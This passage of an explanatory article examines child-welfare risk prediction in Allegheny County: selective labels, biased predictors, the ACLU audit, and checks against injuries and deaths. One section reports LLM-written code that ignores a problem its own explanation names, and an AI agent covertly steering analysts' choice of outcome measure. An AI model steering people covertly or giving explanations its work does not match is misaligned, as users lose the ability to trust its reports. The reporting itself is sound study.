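The choice of outcome is another weakness. Allegheny dropped its repeat-report model partly because new reports often do not indicate serious harm. An investigation might also reduce new reports without making a child safer, for example if a neighbor stops calling because the agency is already involved. Removal is probably a better sign of danger, but removal data are missing for the families whose risk without an investigation matters most.

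Ignoring the effect of past decisions can also distort comparisons by race. The model that predicts risk if there is no investigation seemed poorly calibrated by race when tested against recorded outcomes, because the county had investigated Black families more often and so reduced their recorded risk. The model was well calibrated in the doubly robust test.

Corrections based on the records can then make a model's errors larger and less equal between groups. In the simulated data, Coston and colleagues adjusted a model so that two groups had equal error rates in the records. Before the adjustment, the average rate of missed risk without treatment was 50% in both groups. Afterward, it was 58% in one group and 64% in the other, which had received less treatment.

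### Comparing decision-makers

If some screeners investigate more cases than others, their extra investigations can reveal outcomes that would have gone unobserved with a screener who investigates fewer. Shen and colleagues cite a 2017 method by Lakkaraju and others that uses such differences to test a model without guessing every missing outcome.

To apply this method to a hotline, suppose two screeners each take 1,000 similar calls. One investigates 800, which lead to 90 removals, and the other investigates 500, which lead to 60. From the first screener's 800 investigated calls, the analyst discards the 300 that the model scored lowest. If the remaining 500 led to 80 removals, that is 20 more than the second screener's calls led to, with the same number of investigations.

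This works only if the two screeners receive similar calls, for example because callers reach whoever is free. The records need not show every reason for a screener's decision. Allegheny may have suitable variation, since Chouldechova and colleagues found that some supervisors overrode mandatory investigations more often than others. But the method only compares ways of choosing calls, so it cannot estimate a family's risk. It also provides no information about the 200 calls that even the more active screener closed.

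### Bounds on the hidden outcomes

Without assuming anything about screened-out families, analysts can calculate the lowest and highest removal rates that fit the records. In the second version's data, 56% of records had a removal label. If the county removed 13% of those children, as it did among children screened in from 2010 to 2016, the removed children account for 7% of all records. The overall rate would then be 7% if the county would have removed none of the screened-out children, and about 52% if it would have removed all of them.

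The range is narrower when the agency investigates most of a group. If it investigated three-quarters of a high-scoring group and removed half of those children, the rate for the whole group must be between 37.5% and 62.5%. If it investigated half of a low-scoring group and removed 2% of those children, the rate could be anywhere from 1% to 51%. The records alone are therefore almost useless for showing that low-scoring children are safe.

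Analysts can still make some comparisons between algorithms when labels are missing. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, studied the trade-off between accuracy and equal treatment of two groups. For certain measures of accuracy and fairness, analysts may be able to prove from the records that an existing algorithm is worse than it needs to be, whatever the missing labels are. In that case, the method constructs an alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair. If screening decisions depend only on recorded facts, analysts can estimate the trade-off itself. The results are theoretical so far, and applications are under development.

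A compromise is to assume that hidden outcomes differ from recorded ones, but only up to a limit. Mansouri (2026), in *Hidden Tails*, sets this limit with a number, Γ (gamma). Among cases with the same recorded facts:

recorded odds ÷ Γ ≤ hidden odds ≤ recorded odds × Γ

If Γ = 3, the removal rate among screened-out children in the low-scoring group would be between 0.7% and 5.8%. The range for the whole group would shrink from 1–51% to about 1.3–3.9%. Analysts cannot tell from the records whether 3 is large enough, so they must justify the number with other evidence or report results for several values.

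Mansouri uses this limit to bound a model's average loss over the cases it predicts worst, such as the 5% with the largest losses. This group is defined by prediction error rather than by high scores, so it could include a child with a very low score who is later badly hurt. An average over all cases could hide such errors, many of which might involve families that nobody investigated.

Without a limit on what the hidden labels could be, even infinitely many records may not show which of two models has the worse tail. Mansouri gives an example in which a quarter of cases have labels, half of them 0 and half 1. One model always predicts 0 and the other always predicts 1. If every hidden label is 0, the first model is wrong in a quarter of its worst half of cases, and the second is wrong in all of its worst half. If every hidden label is 1, the results are reversed.

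Collecting a few well-chosen labels can greatly reduce uncertainty. Mansouri hid known repayment outcomes in loan data. Recovering about 16% of them removed a median of 61% of the estimated uncertainty at a fixed loss threshold when the method chose which ones to recover, compared with 16% when they were chosen at random.

The approach would be harder to use in child welfare. An outcome the lender didn't observe may already be recorded in another database, and so may a child's hospital visit. But no database records whether the county would have removed a child after an investigation that never took place. To learn that, the county would have to investigate some of the reports it would normally close, while the facts could still be established.

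### Expert estimates as labels

Experts can also estimate the missing outcomes. Shen and colleagues studied 2,497 patients treated after a cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them (57%), doctors limited treatment or another fatal event occurred first, so nobody could know whether they would have recovered with continued treatment. Three to five experts reviewed each of these cases and estimated the patient's chance of regaining consciousness and leaving the hospital alive if life support had continued.

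Researchers had often counted patients whose treatment was withdrawn as not recovering. Models trained on those labels largely learn to predict when doctors withdraw treatment, just as a model trained with closed reports labeled "not removed" partly learns to predict which reports screeners close. Shen and colleagues instead used the experts' estimates as additional labels, and tested models separately on patients with known outcomes and on those with expert estimates.

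Models with similar AUCs for patients with known outcomes could give quite different probabilities to the other patients. When Shen and colleagues trained their model to agree more closely with the experts, it generally became less accurate for the patients with known outcomes. The experts may have been wrong, or the two groups of patients may have differed in ways that one model could not fit. Developers cannot tell which from the data, so they have to decide how much weight to give the experts.

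A county could ask experienced caseworkers to review a sample of closed reports in the same way. Their estimates would be most useful if they had information the original screener lacked. If they relied on the same call notes and shared the screener's assumptions, the new labels might mainly repeat the original judgment. Reviews are also expensive, and Shen and colleagues do not suggest that every hospital should collect them.

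### Whether language models choose the right target

Analysts increasingly ask language models to write the code for predictive models, so the AI system may choose the target. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) tested 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic on child welfare, healthcare and employment tasks in which past decisions had affected the recorded outcomes. The code passed if it estimated what the risk would be without the intervention, either by training on untreated cases or by using suitable weights.

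The researchers tested six models in August 2026 and five newer ones available in September. The table shows how often the code passed when the request gave no hint about the problem.

| Task | Six earlier models | Five newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Child welfare | 0% | 23% |
| Healthcare | 0% | 2% |
| Employment | 20% | 78% |

When the request specified the target, the necessary assumption and the estimation method, 99–100% of the code passed. The newer models almost always succeeded with only a plain description of the intervention and how the agency would use the predictions, while the earlier models had mixed results.

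In 86 of the newer models' 150 answers to child welfare requests without a hint, the explanation mentioned that decisions affect outcomes, but the code did not account for this. Some answers described the result as risk under past screening practice, which is a legitimate thing to predict and which a request without a hint does not clearly rule out. The failures are therefore partly due to vague requests, but an analyst who runs the code without reading the explanation could still deploy a model that ranks type A below type B.

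The study tested only whether the code dealt with past decisions, not whether a model would identify a new report as a poor measure of harm. Analysts may also miss this problem. Zhang and Coston cite an Anthropic study in which 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI agent had been instructed, at random, to favor.

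## Who is in the highest-risk group

Agencies often define the highest-risk group by its size. A program that takes the top 5% of 10,000 newborns flags 500 of them each year. If serious maltreatment halved or doubled across the county and the ranking stayed the same, the program would flag the same 500 children.

Allegheny County's hotline scores are a partial exception, because their cut-offs come from old records. According to the ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details* (2023), a child reported in 2021 scored 20 if their predicted probability would have been in the top 5% of the test records from 2010 to 2014. The share of newly reported children who score 20 can therefore drift from 5%.

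Who is in the highest-risk group also depends on the population being ranked. The county later removed about 20% of the children in Hello Baby's top 5% from their homes, compared with 13% of all the children it screened in from the hotline. A typical child in the newborn program's top 5% would therefore be at only somewhat above-average risk among investigated children. Membership also depends on the label the model predicts and on whether the agency ranks children or whole families.

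### Equal harm, unequal records

Suppose a county has two groups of 10,000 children each, and 4% of each group suffer serious maltreatment. The agency detects 60% of the cases in one group and 20% in the other, and it records no false cases. A model predicts the records perfectly and flags every child who has one.

| | Well-recorded group | Under-recorded group |
|---|---|---|
| Seriously maltreated | 400 | 400 |
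| Recorded and flagged | 240 | 80 |
| Maltreated but not flagged | 160 | 320 |
| Share of all flags | 75% | 25% |

The well-recorded group accounts for 75% of the flags, although the two groups suffer equal harm. Tested against the records, the model has an AUC of 1 and is perfectly calibrated in both groups, because every child it gives a 100% risk has a record and every child it gives a 0% risk has none. But an unflagged child in the under-recorded group is about twice as likely to have been maltreated as one in the well-recorded group (3.2% against 1.6%).

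With a more realistic model, a small cut-off can make the imbalance even worse. Suppose 1,000 children in each group live in families with visible troubles, and half of the maltreated children are among them. A model that is calibrated to the records would make these predictions:

| | True rate | Prediction, well-recorded group | Prediction, under-recorded group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Families with visible troubles | 20% | 12% | 4% |
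| Other families | 2.2% | 1.3% | 0.4% |

If the agency flags the top 5% of the 20,000 children, all 1,000 it flags are from the well-recorded group, even though 1,000 children in the under-recorded group face the same 20% risk. If it flags the top 10%, it includes both sets of children and the groups are equally represented. Unequal recording can therefore exclude a group completely at one cut-off and have no effect on its share at another.

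Some evidence suggests that child welfare agencies record Black and White families unequally. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) cites a study by Baron and others of hotline calls in Michigan, which found that calls about Black children were 55% more likely to lead to foster care than calls about White children with the same potential for future maltreatment. The study measured future maltreatment by whether a new investigation followed within six months, so unequal recording may affect that measure too. Other studies found that doctors were more likely to report possible abuse when the child was Black, and to overlook it when the child was White.

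Rittenhouse and colleagues also cite evidence that the risk of maltreatment itself differs by race, largely because of poverty. In several studies, controlling for income reduced the racial gaps in reports and foster care placements, and sometimes reversed them. Real differences and unequal recording could both contribute to the gap in the records, which would then be wider than the gap in harm.

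Allegheny County says on its web page that the score estimates the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years", but the model predicts whether the child will be removed from home.

### Predictors that count contact with agencies

In the example above, the model favors the well-recorded group only if it can tell the two groups apart. Otherwise, it would predict 8% for all 2,000 children in families with visible troubles, and the top 5% would include about equal numbers from each group.

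Allegheny's model does not use race, but it uses many predictors that count a family's contact with public agencies. In the second version, Vaithianathan and colleagues report, these include earlier reports, a parent's time in jail, recent case openings and placements, and whether Medicaid paid for the child's birth. The second version also uses the type of allegation, which the first version left out.

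These counts depend on what a family does and on how closely agencies watch it. If the agency detected earlier maltreatment at the same 60% and 20% rates, a child in the well-recorded group would be three times as likely to have a record as a child with the same history in the other group. The model could then use past records to identify the well-recorded group, and this pattern would match the label because future records are also more common in that group.

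The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) measured how often some of these records appeared in Allegheny's data for 2010 to 2014. Like the county, it counted a household as Black if at least one person on the report was recorded as Black.

| Record for anyone in the household | Black households | Non-Black households |
|---|---|---|
| Ever on juvenile probation | 27% | 9% |
| Ever in the county jail | 65% | 40% |
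| Ever eligible for certain public benefits | 97% | 80% |

The jail record counts regardless of the charge, even without a conviction. A family also cannot remove an "ever" predictor by staying out of trouble, because it records whether something has ever happened. The second version did not use the public benefit records.

Gerchick, Jegede and colleagues, who carried out the ACLU's audit, point out that the county's behavioral health data cover only publicly provided care. A parent who pays privately for the same treatment leaves no record in those data, so a behavioral health flag partly measures income.

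Some contact, such as several recent reports from different people, is real evidence of danger. Screeners could also look up the same records before the county had a model. But a model applies its weights to every family, whereas a screener might ignore an old jail record that had nothing to do with the child.

Families with no earlier contact have fewer ways to reach a high score. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment with a similar tool in another county, reports that 71% of the sample had a family history with child protective services. It notes that the model had to rely on variation in other predictors for the other 29%.

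### When an extra predictor makes a score worse

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) proves that when the label is biased, adding a predictor can improve predictions of the label while making predictions of the true outcome worse. Developers often assume that more data cannot hurt, because a model can give a useless predictor little or no weight.

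Let Y be the true outcome, Y′ the label, X the predictors already in the model, and Z a predictor that developers might add. They should leave Z out if these two quantities have opposite signs:

- Cov(Y′, Z | X), the relationship between Z and the label among cases with the same X
- Cov(Y, Z | X), the relationship between Z and the true outcome among those same cases

In that case, leaving Z out of the model does not increase its average squared error in predicting the true outcome. The rule assumes that the best prediction of the label is linear in Z, which is always true when Z is a yes-or-no variable.

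In a child welfare example of the rule, two neighborhoods each have 1,000 families, of which 100 are dangerous. Serious harm later occurs in half of the dangerous families and in none of the others.

| | Closely watched neighborhood | Rarely watched neighborhood |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous families with an earlier report | 80 | 40 |
| Other families with an earlier report | 320 | 40 |
| Share of reported families that are dangerous | 20% | 50% |
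| Share of reported families with later harm | 10% | 25% |
| Share of that harm the agency records | 80% | 20% |
| Share of reported families with a recorded outcome | 8% | 5% |

A report is weaker evidence of danger in the closely watched neighborhood, because even safe families there are often reported. But later harm is also more likely to be recorded there. On average, reported families in that neighborhood therefore experience less harm but have more recorded outcomes than reported families elsewhere.

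A model that used the neighborhood would tend to rank reported families where harm occurred below those where it did not. Its AUC among reported families would be 0.53 measured against the records but 0.40 measured against actual harm. Without the neighborhood, the model would give every reported family the same risk, and both AUCs would be 0.50. An analyst who had only the records would therefore choose the model that used the neighborhood, even though it ranks actual harm worse.

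The proof compares two effects of adding Z:

change in average squared error = extra spread in predictions − 2 × covariance of that spread with the true outcome

If the extra spread is negatively correlated with the true outcome, the error must rise. The error can also rise when Z is weakly related to the true outcome in the right direction, if the model gives Z too much weight. The opposite-signs rule therefore identifies only some of the harmful predictors.

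Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested the idea on 25,918 felony arrest cases from a large US county. One model used age and past arrests, and another also used whether the arrest happened in a heavily policed area. Nobody could observe all the later crimes, so the researchers simulated them under different assumptions. The simpler model was better if people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to offend than others with the same age and arrest record, but the model with location was better if they were sufficiently more likely to offend. The researchers could not tell from the arrest data which assumption was right.

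Their healthcare test is stronger evidence because the data included a more direct measure of need. Some US health systems choose patients for extra care by predicting their future medical costs. The researchers trained two models to predict costs, one on 150 predictors, including demographics and past costs, and the other on only the 128 that described current health. They then checked which patients had at least three chronic diseases the following year. At every program size, choosing patients with the smaller model enrolled more high-need patients and more Black patients. The data were a synthetic copy of real patient records, made to protect privacy.

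Neither test shows that Allegheny should drop its contact-counting predictors. Earlier reports about a child probably correlate positively with both real harm and removal, so the opposite-signs rule would not exclude them. The case is weaker for keeping predictors with little direct bearing on the child's safety, such as a relative's juvenile probation years ago. Developers can measure how such a predictor relates to removal, but they need an outcome from outside the agency to learn how it relates to harm. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting the true outcome for a small sample if collecting it for everyone is too expensive. They also show that extra predictors still generally help if label errors are random and unrelated to the predictors.

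### One score for the whole household

Allegheny's model scores each child, but the screener makes one decision about whether to investigate the report as a whole. A report's score is the highest among its children, so under the second version's rules, a cut-off that covers 15% of child records flagged about 24% of reports.

If siblings' scores were unrelated, the chance that a report with n children included a score of at least 18 would be:

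1 − 0.85ⁿ

If each child has a 15% chance of scoring as high-risk and siblings' scores are unrelated, the chance that a report includes at least one high-risk child is 15% with one child, 28% with two, 39% with three and 48% with four. Siblings share many of the same predictors, so their scores are usually closer together and the real increase is smaller. Rittenhouse and colleagues counted an average of 2.27 children per general protective services report. If scores were unrelated, roughly 30% of reports would be in the high-risk group, but the actual share is 24%.

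The ACLU illustrates the effect with three siblings aged 5, 10 and 15, whose scores are 5, 10 and 18. A report alleges neglect of only the five-year-old. The county would label the whole report high-risk because of the oldest child's score, and would investigate by default.

This rule is defensible because county staff must assess every child on a report, not just the alleged victim, and a family with one child in serious danger needs a visit even if the other children are safe. The chance that the county will remove at least one child is also at least as high as the chance that it will remove the child at highest risk. But the rule gives larger families more chances to be flagged, and the screener can't tell whether the high score belongs to the alleged victim.

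The county could keep the household as its unit and still correct the share it flags by ranking reports and flagging the top 15%. It could also show every child's score, as the tool in *Better Together?* did, although that tool displayed the household's highest score most prominently.

The choice of unit affects racial groups differently, partly because reports involving Black children tend to list more children. The ACLU also found that Black households had higher average scores than non-Black households of the same size, so family size is not the only reason.

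### The ACLU's audit

The ACLU and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group obtained de-identified records from the county for 2010 to 2014, with about 800 variables. They also received the weights for several versions of the model and three months of scores from early 2021. They mainly studied the version in use when the county sent the data in July 2021, which they called "V2.1". The county labels scores from July 2019 onward "V3", so the two may number the versions differently.

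The auditors checked how the results changed across six versions of the test. The versions combined four ways of presenting scores (each child's own score, the alleged victim's score, the household's highest score, and the high-risk and low-risk labels) with two ways of counting outcomes (by child or by household).

When each child kept an individual score, similar shares of Black and non-Black families received every score except 1 and 20. With one score per household, Black households scored above 10 more often than non-Black households, with an especially large gap at 20. Under the county's labels, 33% of Black households would have been high-risk, compared with 20% of non-Black households.

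The auditors also retrained the model without certain predictors:

- Removing juvenile probation data lowered the AUC from 0.739 to 0.737. Among households with a juvenile probation record, it reduced the share labeled high-risk by more than 10%.
- Removing all the "ever" predictors also gave an AUC of 0.737. Among reports with records for at least five people, the model had recommended investigation for 47.4% of Black households and 30% of non-Black ones. The gap fell from 17.4 to 15.6 percentage points.
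- Removing behavioral health data changed the AUC by less than 0.01.

Behavioral health records can reveal a disability. The auditors found people in the data who matched on every predictor except whether the alleged perpetrator had any behavioral health history. Scores were 0 to 3 points higher with that history. Three points could raise a child's score from 15 to 18, the cut-off for the high-risk label.

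These results are good evidence that the design affects who is in the high-risk group, but weaker evidence that the county could change the design without losing accuracy. A fall of 0.002 in AUC is too small to distinguish from chance in a test of this size, but it does not show whether the redesigned high-risk group would include as many of the children whom the county later removed.

The 33% and 20% figures also cannot show how much of the racial gap reflects danger rather than unequal recording. Calibrating the 2018 study's model to removals would have put more Black children in the highest-risk group, so a critic who thinks Black children are already overrepresented there is mainly disputing whether removals measure harm fairly. The auditors estimated the racial figures by applying the later model to reports made before the county had any tool, so the figures do not describe decisions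 that screeners actually made.

### The county's and developers' replies

The auditors asked the county for comment in January and February 2023 but received none before publishing. Fortune (2023) reported that the county defended the disability-related predictors, saying that they could help predict removal and that it was "not aware of any concerns" about them from earlier evaluations or community feedback. ABC17 News reported that a county spokesman did not answer detailed questions about criticisms of the data, including the ACLU's.

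The Allegheny County Department of Human Services comes closer to replying to the audit in its 2024 research summary, although it does not cite the audit. The department writes that the concerns parents, lawyers and social workers raised in another study appear unjustified, and argues that the tool has reduced racial disparities. It also suggests showing screeners several scores for different outcomes instead of a single score.

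Rittenhouse and colleagues compare the tool with the human decisions that came before it, and also conclude that it narrowed racial gaps. Two of the three researchers built the tool under contract to the county, which they disclose.

The county and the developers compare the tool with screeners working without it, while the ACLU compares it with other ways of building it. Both could be right, since a tool might narrow the racial gap that screeners produced and still leave a wider gap than a different design would. Liu and colleagues note that the tool's creators can defend using public-service records as a way to improve accuracy, whereas critics see a debatable choice about whom to scrutinize. The audit found small changes in AUC, which weakens the accuracy defense for the predictors it tested.

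### How much the group changes between models

Equally accurate models can flag different families. When Vaithianathan and colleagues compared methods for the second version, three of them performed almost equally well on the test reports:

| | LASSO | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.760 | 0.763 | 0.758 |
| Reports flagged as high-risk | 23.8% | 25.1% | 26.2% |
| Precision | 47.6% | 47.6% | 46.2% |
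| Recall | 53.7% | 56.6% | 57.4% |
| Black share of flagged children | 36.8% | 36.1% | 35.2% |

The developers say the share of reports flagged varied because the models "identify different families". Every model gives the same share of child records a score of 18 to 20, so XGBoost probably spread its high scores over more households.

LASSO flagged 53.7% of the reports that led to a removal, and the random forest flagged 56.6%. From these totals alone, the share of those reports flagged by both models could be anywhere from 10.3% (53.7 + 56.6 − 100) to 53.7%.

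Two models whose scores are highly correlated can still place different children in the highest-risk group. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings. The table shows how many of the children flagged by one model would also be flagged by the other, if both flag the same share and their scores follow a joint normal distribution.

| Correlation between scores | Top 15% | Top 5% | Top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
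| 0.95 | About 80% | About 74% | About 67% |
| 0.90 | About 72% | About 64% | About 54% |

Even at a correlation of 0.95, about a quarter of the top 5% would change. In a smaller group, a larger share of members are close enough to the cut-off that a slight change in score would move them out.

Which reports fall in Allegheny's highest-risk group can depend on the version of the model. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, the county updated the second version in January 2019, soon after introducing it, because the available data had changed, and was using V3 by July. They describe scores from different versions as strongly correlated, but note that a report with a V3 score of 18 to 20 may have scored below the high-risk cut-off under the version the screener saw.

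Some modeling choices have no single right answer. The ACLU quotes the developers as describing their threshold for selecting predictors in the first version as "rather arbitrary" and based on "trial and error". For the second version, the developers chose the simplest LASSO model whose AUC was within one standard error of the best. This is a common way to avoid overfitting, but other models within that margin would have been about as accurate and might have flagged different children.

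An agency that cares only about the total number of correct flags may have no preference between such models, but the choice can determine whether a family near the cut-off is investigated by default. Developers could measure the problem by retraining the model many times on random samples of the records and counting how often each child stays in the top group. Children who nearly always stay there have a more secure ranking, but it isn't necessarily fairer, because versions that learn from the same unequal records may all consistently favor the well-recorded group.

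## Checking scores against injuries and deaths

Tests against an agency's own records cannot show whether a high score reflects danger or close scrutiny. The developers of Allegheny County's models therefore also compared scores with hospital visits and deaths, which they had not used as training labels. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Hospitals and death registries record injuries and deaths independently of the child welfare agency.
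2. Children with higher scores from a model trained on removals have more of these injuries and deaths.
3. Scores that reflected only the agency's response to families would not rise with such outcomes.
4. The scores therefore track harm to children.

Premise 3, which the developers leave implicit, is the weakest. Poverty, for example, could lead to both more injuries and more contact with agencies. Families with higher scores would then have more injuries even if the scores measured nothing about how parents treat their children.

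### Hospital visits and the hotline score

The evidence for premise 2 is strong. Allegheny County's *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2017), which describes the first hotline tool, linked the county's hotline reports to records from Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh. About a quarter of the 64,371 reported children had at least one emergency visit or inpatient stay there. The table uses the highest removal score each child ever received.

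| Reason for hospital visit | Children scoring 1 | Children scoring 20 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-inflicted injury | 0.03% | 0.65% | About 21 |
| Physical assault | 0.18% | 3.14% | About 17 |
| Accidental fall | 3.79% | 5.25% | 1.4 |

Falls rose less steeply with the score than assaults did. This suggests that the score tracks something more specific than how often families use this hospital, which should have raised both about equally. However, the assault category may include fights between teenagers, so it is an imperfect measure of harm by a caregiver.

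A child's highest score could also come after the hospital visit, and a suspicious injury can lead to a report that raises later scores. The developers therefore also averaged the scores that children received in the two years before a visit. The average was 15.0 for assaults and 12.0 for accidental falls. The injuries cannot have raised these earlier scores, so some of the association is predictive.

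### Cancer as a placebo test

In 2019, Vaithianathan and colleagues repeated the check for the second version of the tool, using all 82,211 of its child records. They divided the odds of a hospital visit after a high-risk report by the odds after any other report.

The study included cancer as a placebo test. Maltreatment is not a recognized cause of childhood cancer, so if children with high scores have more hospital visits for cancer, something other than maltreatment probably links the scores to hospital records. High-scoring families might live closer to the hospital, for example, or their records might be easier to match.

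| Hospital visit after the report | All children | Black children | Non-Black children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1.73 | 1.41 | 1.89 |
| Abusive injury | 1.46 | 1.23 | 1.60 |
| Suicide-related | 1.71 | 1.30 | 2.23 |
| Cancer | 1.23 | 0.90 | 1.68 |

The team found no strong correlation with cancer and took this to suggest that the tool was identifying children at risk of "abuse-related injuries only". The table does not support the word "only", because high-risk reports were more strongly associated with injuries in general than with abusive injuries.

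The placebo test failed for non-Black children. Their odds ratio for cancer (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 2.43) was higher than their odds ratio for abusive injury. This could still be due to chance, because childhood cancer is rare. The interval is also too narrow if the team didn't allow for children with cancer who appear on several reports and so are counted several times. But if some factor unrelated to maltreatment raises hospital visits this much, it could explain the whole association with abusive injury.

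Dividing each odds ratio by the one for cancer gives a rough correction, assuming the unknown factor affects all visits equally. For abusive injury, the corrected ratios are 1.19 for all children, 1.37 for Black children and 0.95 for non-Black children. If the two estimates are treated as independent, all three 95% intervals include 1, and the interval for all children is about 0.9 to 1.6. The check therefore does not show that high scores predict abusive injuries any better than they predict cancer. The evidence is stronger for injuries of any kind, where the corrected ratio for all children is 1.41, with an interval of about 1.1 to 1.8.

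The real association between scores and injuries may be stronger than the measured one, because the county removed many high-scoring children from their homes and helped other families, which could have prevented some injuries.

A later study, *Hospital Injury Encounters of Children Identified by a Predictive Risk Model* (Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, 2020), gives the developers better support. It compared the top 5% of scores with the bottom half among 47,305 reported children. The rates of abusive injury were 2.0% and 0.2%, and the rates of injury of any kind were 14.5% and 4.9%. Scores had no association with cancer. Abusive injuries rose much more steeply than injuries overall, as they should if the score tracks maltreatment.

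Part of the tenfold difference comes from leaving out the middle 45% of children by score. The 2019 check compared high-risk reports with all others, which gives smaller ratios. The absolute risk is low, since 98% of the highest-scoring children had no recorded visit for an abusive injury. If the rate in the middle group was between the rates in the other two groups, the top 5% accounted for between 9% and 34% of all children with such visits.

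The 2020 study also found a stronger association for White children, which its developers interpret as a sign that the child protection system may be under-protecting them. But the same pattern would appear if Black children's scores depended more on how closely agencies had watched their families and less on the danger the children faced. The failed placebo test also suggests that something other than maltreatment may strengthen the association for non-Black children.

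### Deaths and near-deaths

Hospital codes require a judgment about how an injury happened, but a death is much harder to miss. In their 2025 paper on Hello Baby, Vaithianathan and colleagues call deaths and near-deaths the best "ground truth" measures of harm in administrative data. These events are rare (1.77 per 1,000 births) and include harm from violence and accidents as well as maltreatment. Children in the top 5% of scores were 5.54 times as likely as other children to suffer one.

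If a flag covers a share F of children, and their relative risk is R, then:

share of events in the flagged group = (F × R) ÷ (F × R + 1 − F)

With F = 0.05 and R = 5.54, the top group's share of deaths and near-deaths is 23%, or about 21 of the 93 or so. The other 72 were outside the group. About 0.8% of the 2,626 children in the top group had such an event. The 95% interval for the relative risk, 3.41 to 9.00, corresponds to a share of between 15% and 32%.

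Although the group's relative risk was 5.5, more than 99% of its children had no such event, and about three-quarters of the events happened to children outside it. The same group accounted for 54% of removals, so the score is much better at identifying children whom the county will remove than children who will die or nearly die.

Near-deaths are also not fully independent of the label. A county may remove a child because of a near-fatal injury, in which case a model trained on removals was trained partly on the outcome used to check it. The relative risk also covers all 52,520 births, including those in the training set. Children who died during the follow-up period were not in the training data, so deaths alone are a cleaner test. Deaths from any cause were 3.48 times as common in the top group as among other children (95% interval 2.58 to 4.69). This association is clear, but it includes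 deaths from illness, so it is weaker evidence about maltreatment.

The New Zealand evidence avoids some of these problems. *Injury and Mortality Among Children Identified as at High Risk of Maltreatment* (Vaithianathan, Rouland and Putnam-Hornstein, 2018) describes a model trained on children born in 2010 to predict substantiated maltreatment, then used to score children born in 2011. Deaths after the first month of life were 4.8 times as common in the top 10% of scores as among other children, and 4.2 times as common in the top 20%. By the formula above, about 65% of these deaths were outside the top 10%, and about half were outside the top 20%. Hospitalization was only about twice as common in these high-scoring groups.

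The association also holds in another country, with a different label and a new group of births, but this does not show that maltreatment caused the deaths.

Allegheny County found only 21 children who were killed or critically injured by maltreatment more than 50 days after a hotline report about them. Screeners had closed 10 of those reports. The developers could calculate a removal score for 18 of the 21, and nine of those scored 15 or more. Scores of 15 to 20 cover 30% of child records. If scores were unrelated to these events, five or six of the 18 would be expected in that range, and the chance of finding nine or more would be about 6%.

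The second version had a clearer association, but it was small in absolute terms. Each extra point on the score was associated with an increase of 0.074 per 1,000 in the chance of a later death or near-death, which adds up to about 1.4 per 1,000 between scores of 1 and 20.

The developers' comparison of methods also raises doubts about whether a model that predicts removals better will predict severe harm better. Ordinary logistic regression had an AUC of 0.64 for removals, far below LASSO's 0.76. Yet each additional point on its score was associated with 0.061 more deaths and near-deaths per 1,000, and Vaithianathan and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between this association and LASSO's. However, there were so few deaths that the test could have missed a real difference.

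Hotline scores cover only children who have been reported. A study by Emily Putnam-Hornstein, who later helped develop Allegheny's models, followed children born in California until age five. According to Youth Today's *Maltreatment allegations substantiated or not a risk factor* (2011), only a third of the 381 children who died of intentional injuries had an earlier report, as did 17% of the 1,438 who died of unintentional injuries. Even a perfect hotline model would therefore have missed about two-thirds of the intentional deaths.

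### Poverty as an alternative explanation

Medical records link poverty closely to both injury and suspected maltreatment. Lee, Gonzalez-Izquierdo and Gilbert (2012), in *Risk of Maltreatment-Related Injury*, studied 260,294 admissions of young children to English hospitals for head or neck injuries or fractures. Among children aged one to four, doctors' records contained codes suggesting possible maltreatment in 3.1% of admissions from the most deprived fifth of areas and 1.0% from the least deprived fifth. Poverty might increase maltreatment, or doctors might suspect poor families more readily. Either way, a score that only ranked families by poverty would correlate with these codes.

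Hello Baby's developers tested simpler ways of choosing about 5% of families. They picked families at random from those eligible for Medicaid (public insurance for people with low incomes) or picked mothers aged 19 or younger. These methods gave relative risks of death or near-death between 2.8 and 3.3, compared with 5.5 for the model. About 88% of the model's top group was eligible for Medicaid, compared with 28% of all births, so poverty probably explains much of the association between high scores and these outcomes.

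The model still seems to add something, although the lower end of its interval, 3.4, is barely above the results for the simple rules. This comparison also cannot rule out that families in the model's top group are poorer than the average family on Medicaid.

The model's other associations suggest that it measures a broad range of family difficulties. Mothers in the top group were about 31 times as likely as others to spend a night in the county jail and about 15 times as likely to become homeless. Both ratios are far higher than the ratio for child deaths, partly because the model uses past records of the same kinds of trouble. In New Zealand, high-risk children were also more likely to die of sudden infant death syndrome, according to Healio's *CPS records able to identify children at risk of maltreatment, death* (2018). General disadvantage is an easier explanation for this than abuse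 alone.

The California study offers some evidence against a purely economic explanation. According to Child Welfare Monitor's *Report of Maltreatment*, Putnam-Hornstein found that children with an earlier report died of intentional injuries at 5.9 times the rate of other children, after adjusting for socioeconomic and other risk factors at birth. An earlier report therefore helps predict danger beyond what birth records show about poverty. But birth records measure poverty crudely, and a family's circumstances can worsen after the birth.

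Harm from removal itself cannot be the main reason that children with high scores have more problems later. Rosholm, Bodilsen and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive risk modeling for child maltreatment detection and enhanced decision-making*, tested this with a Danish model that predicts removal within four months of a report. The odds of becoming a crime victim were 5.9 times as high for children whose reports scored 9 or 10 on a 10-point scale as for those whose reports scored 1 or 2. Fractures, mental illness, damaged teeth and truancy also rose with the score. The results were very similar among children for whom the agency had taken no action in those four months.

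Poverty remains a possible explanation, since it could also affect teeth and school attendance. Rosholm and colleagues treat a positive association between a model's scores and such outcomes as necessary but not sufficient evidence that the model predicts maltreatment.

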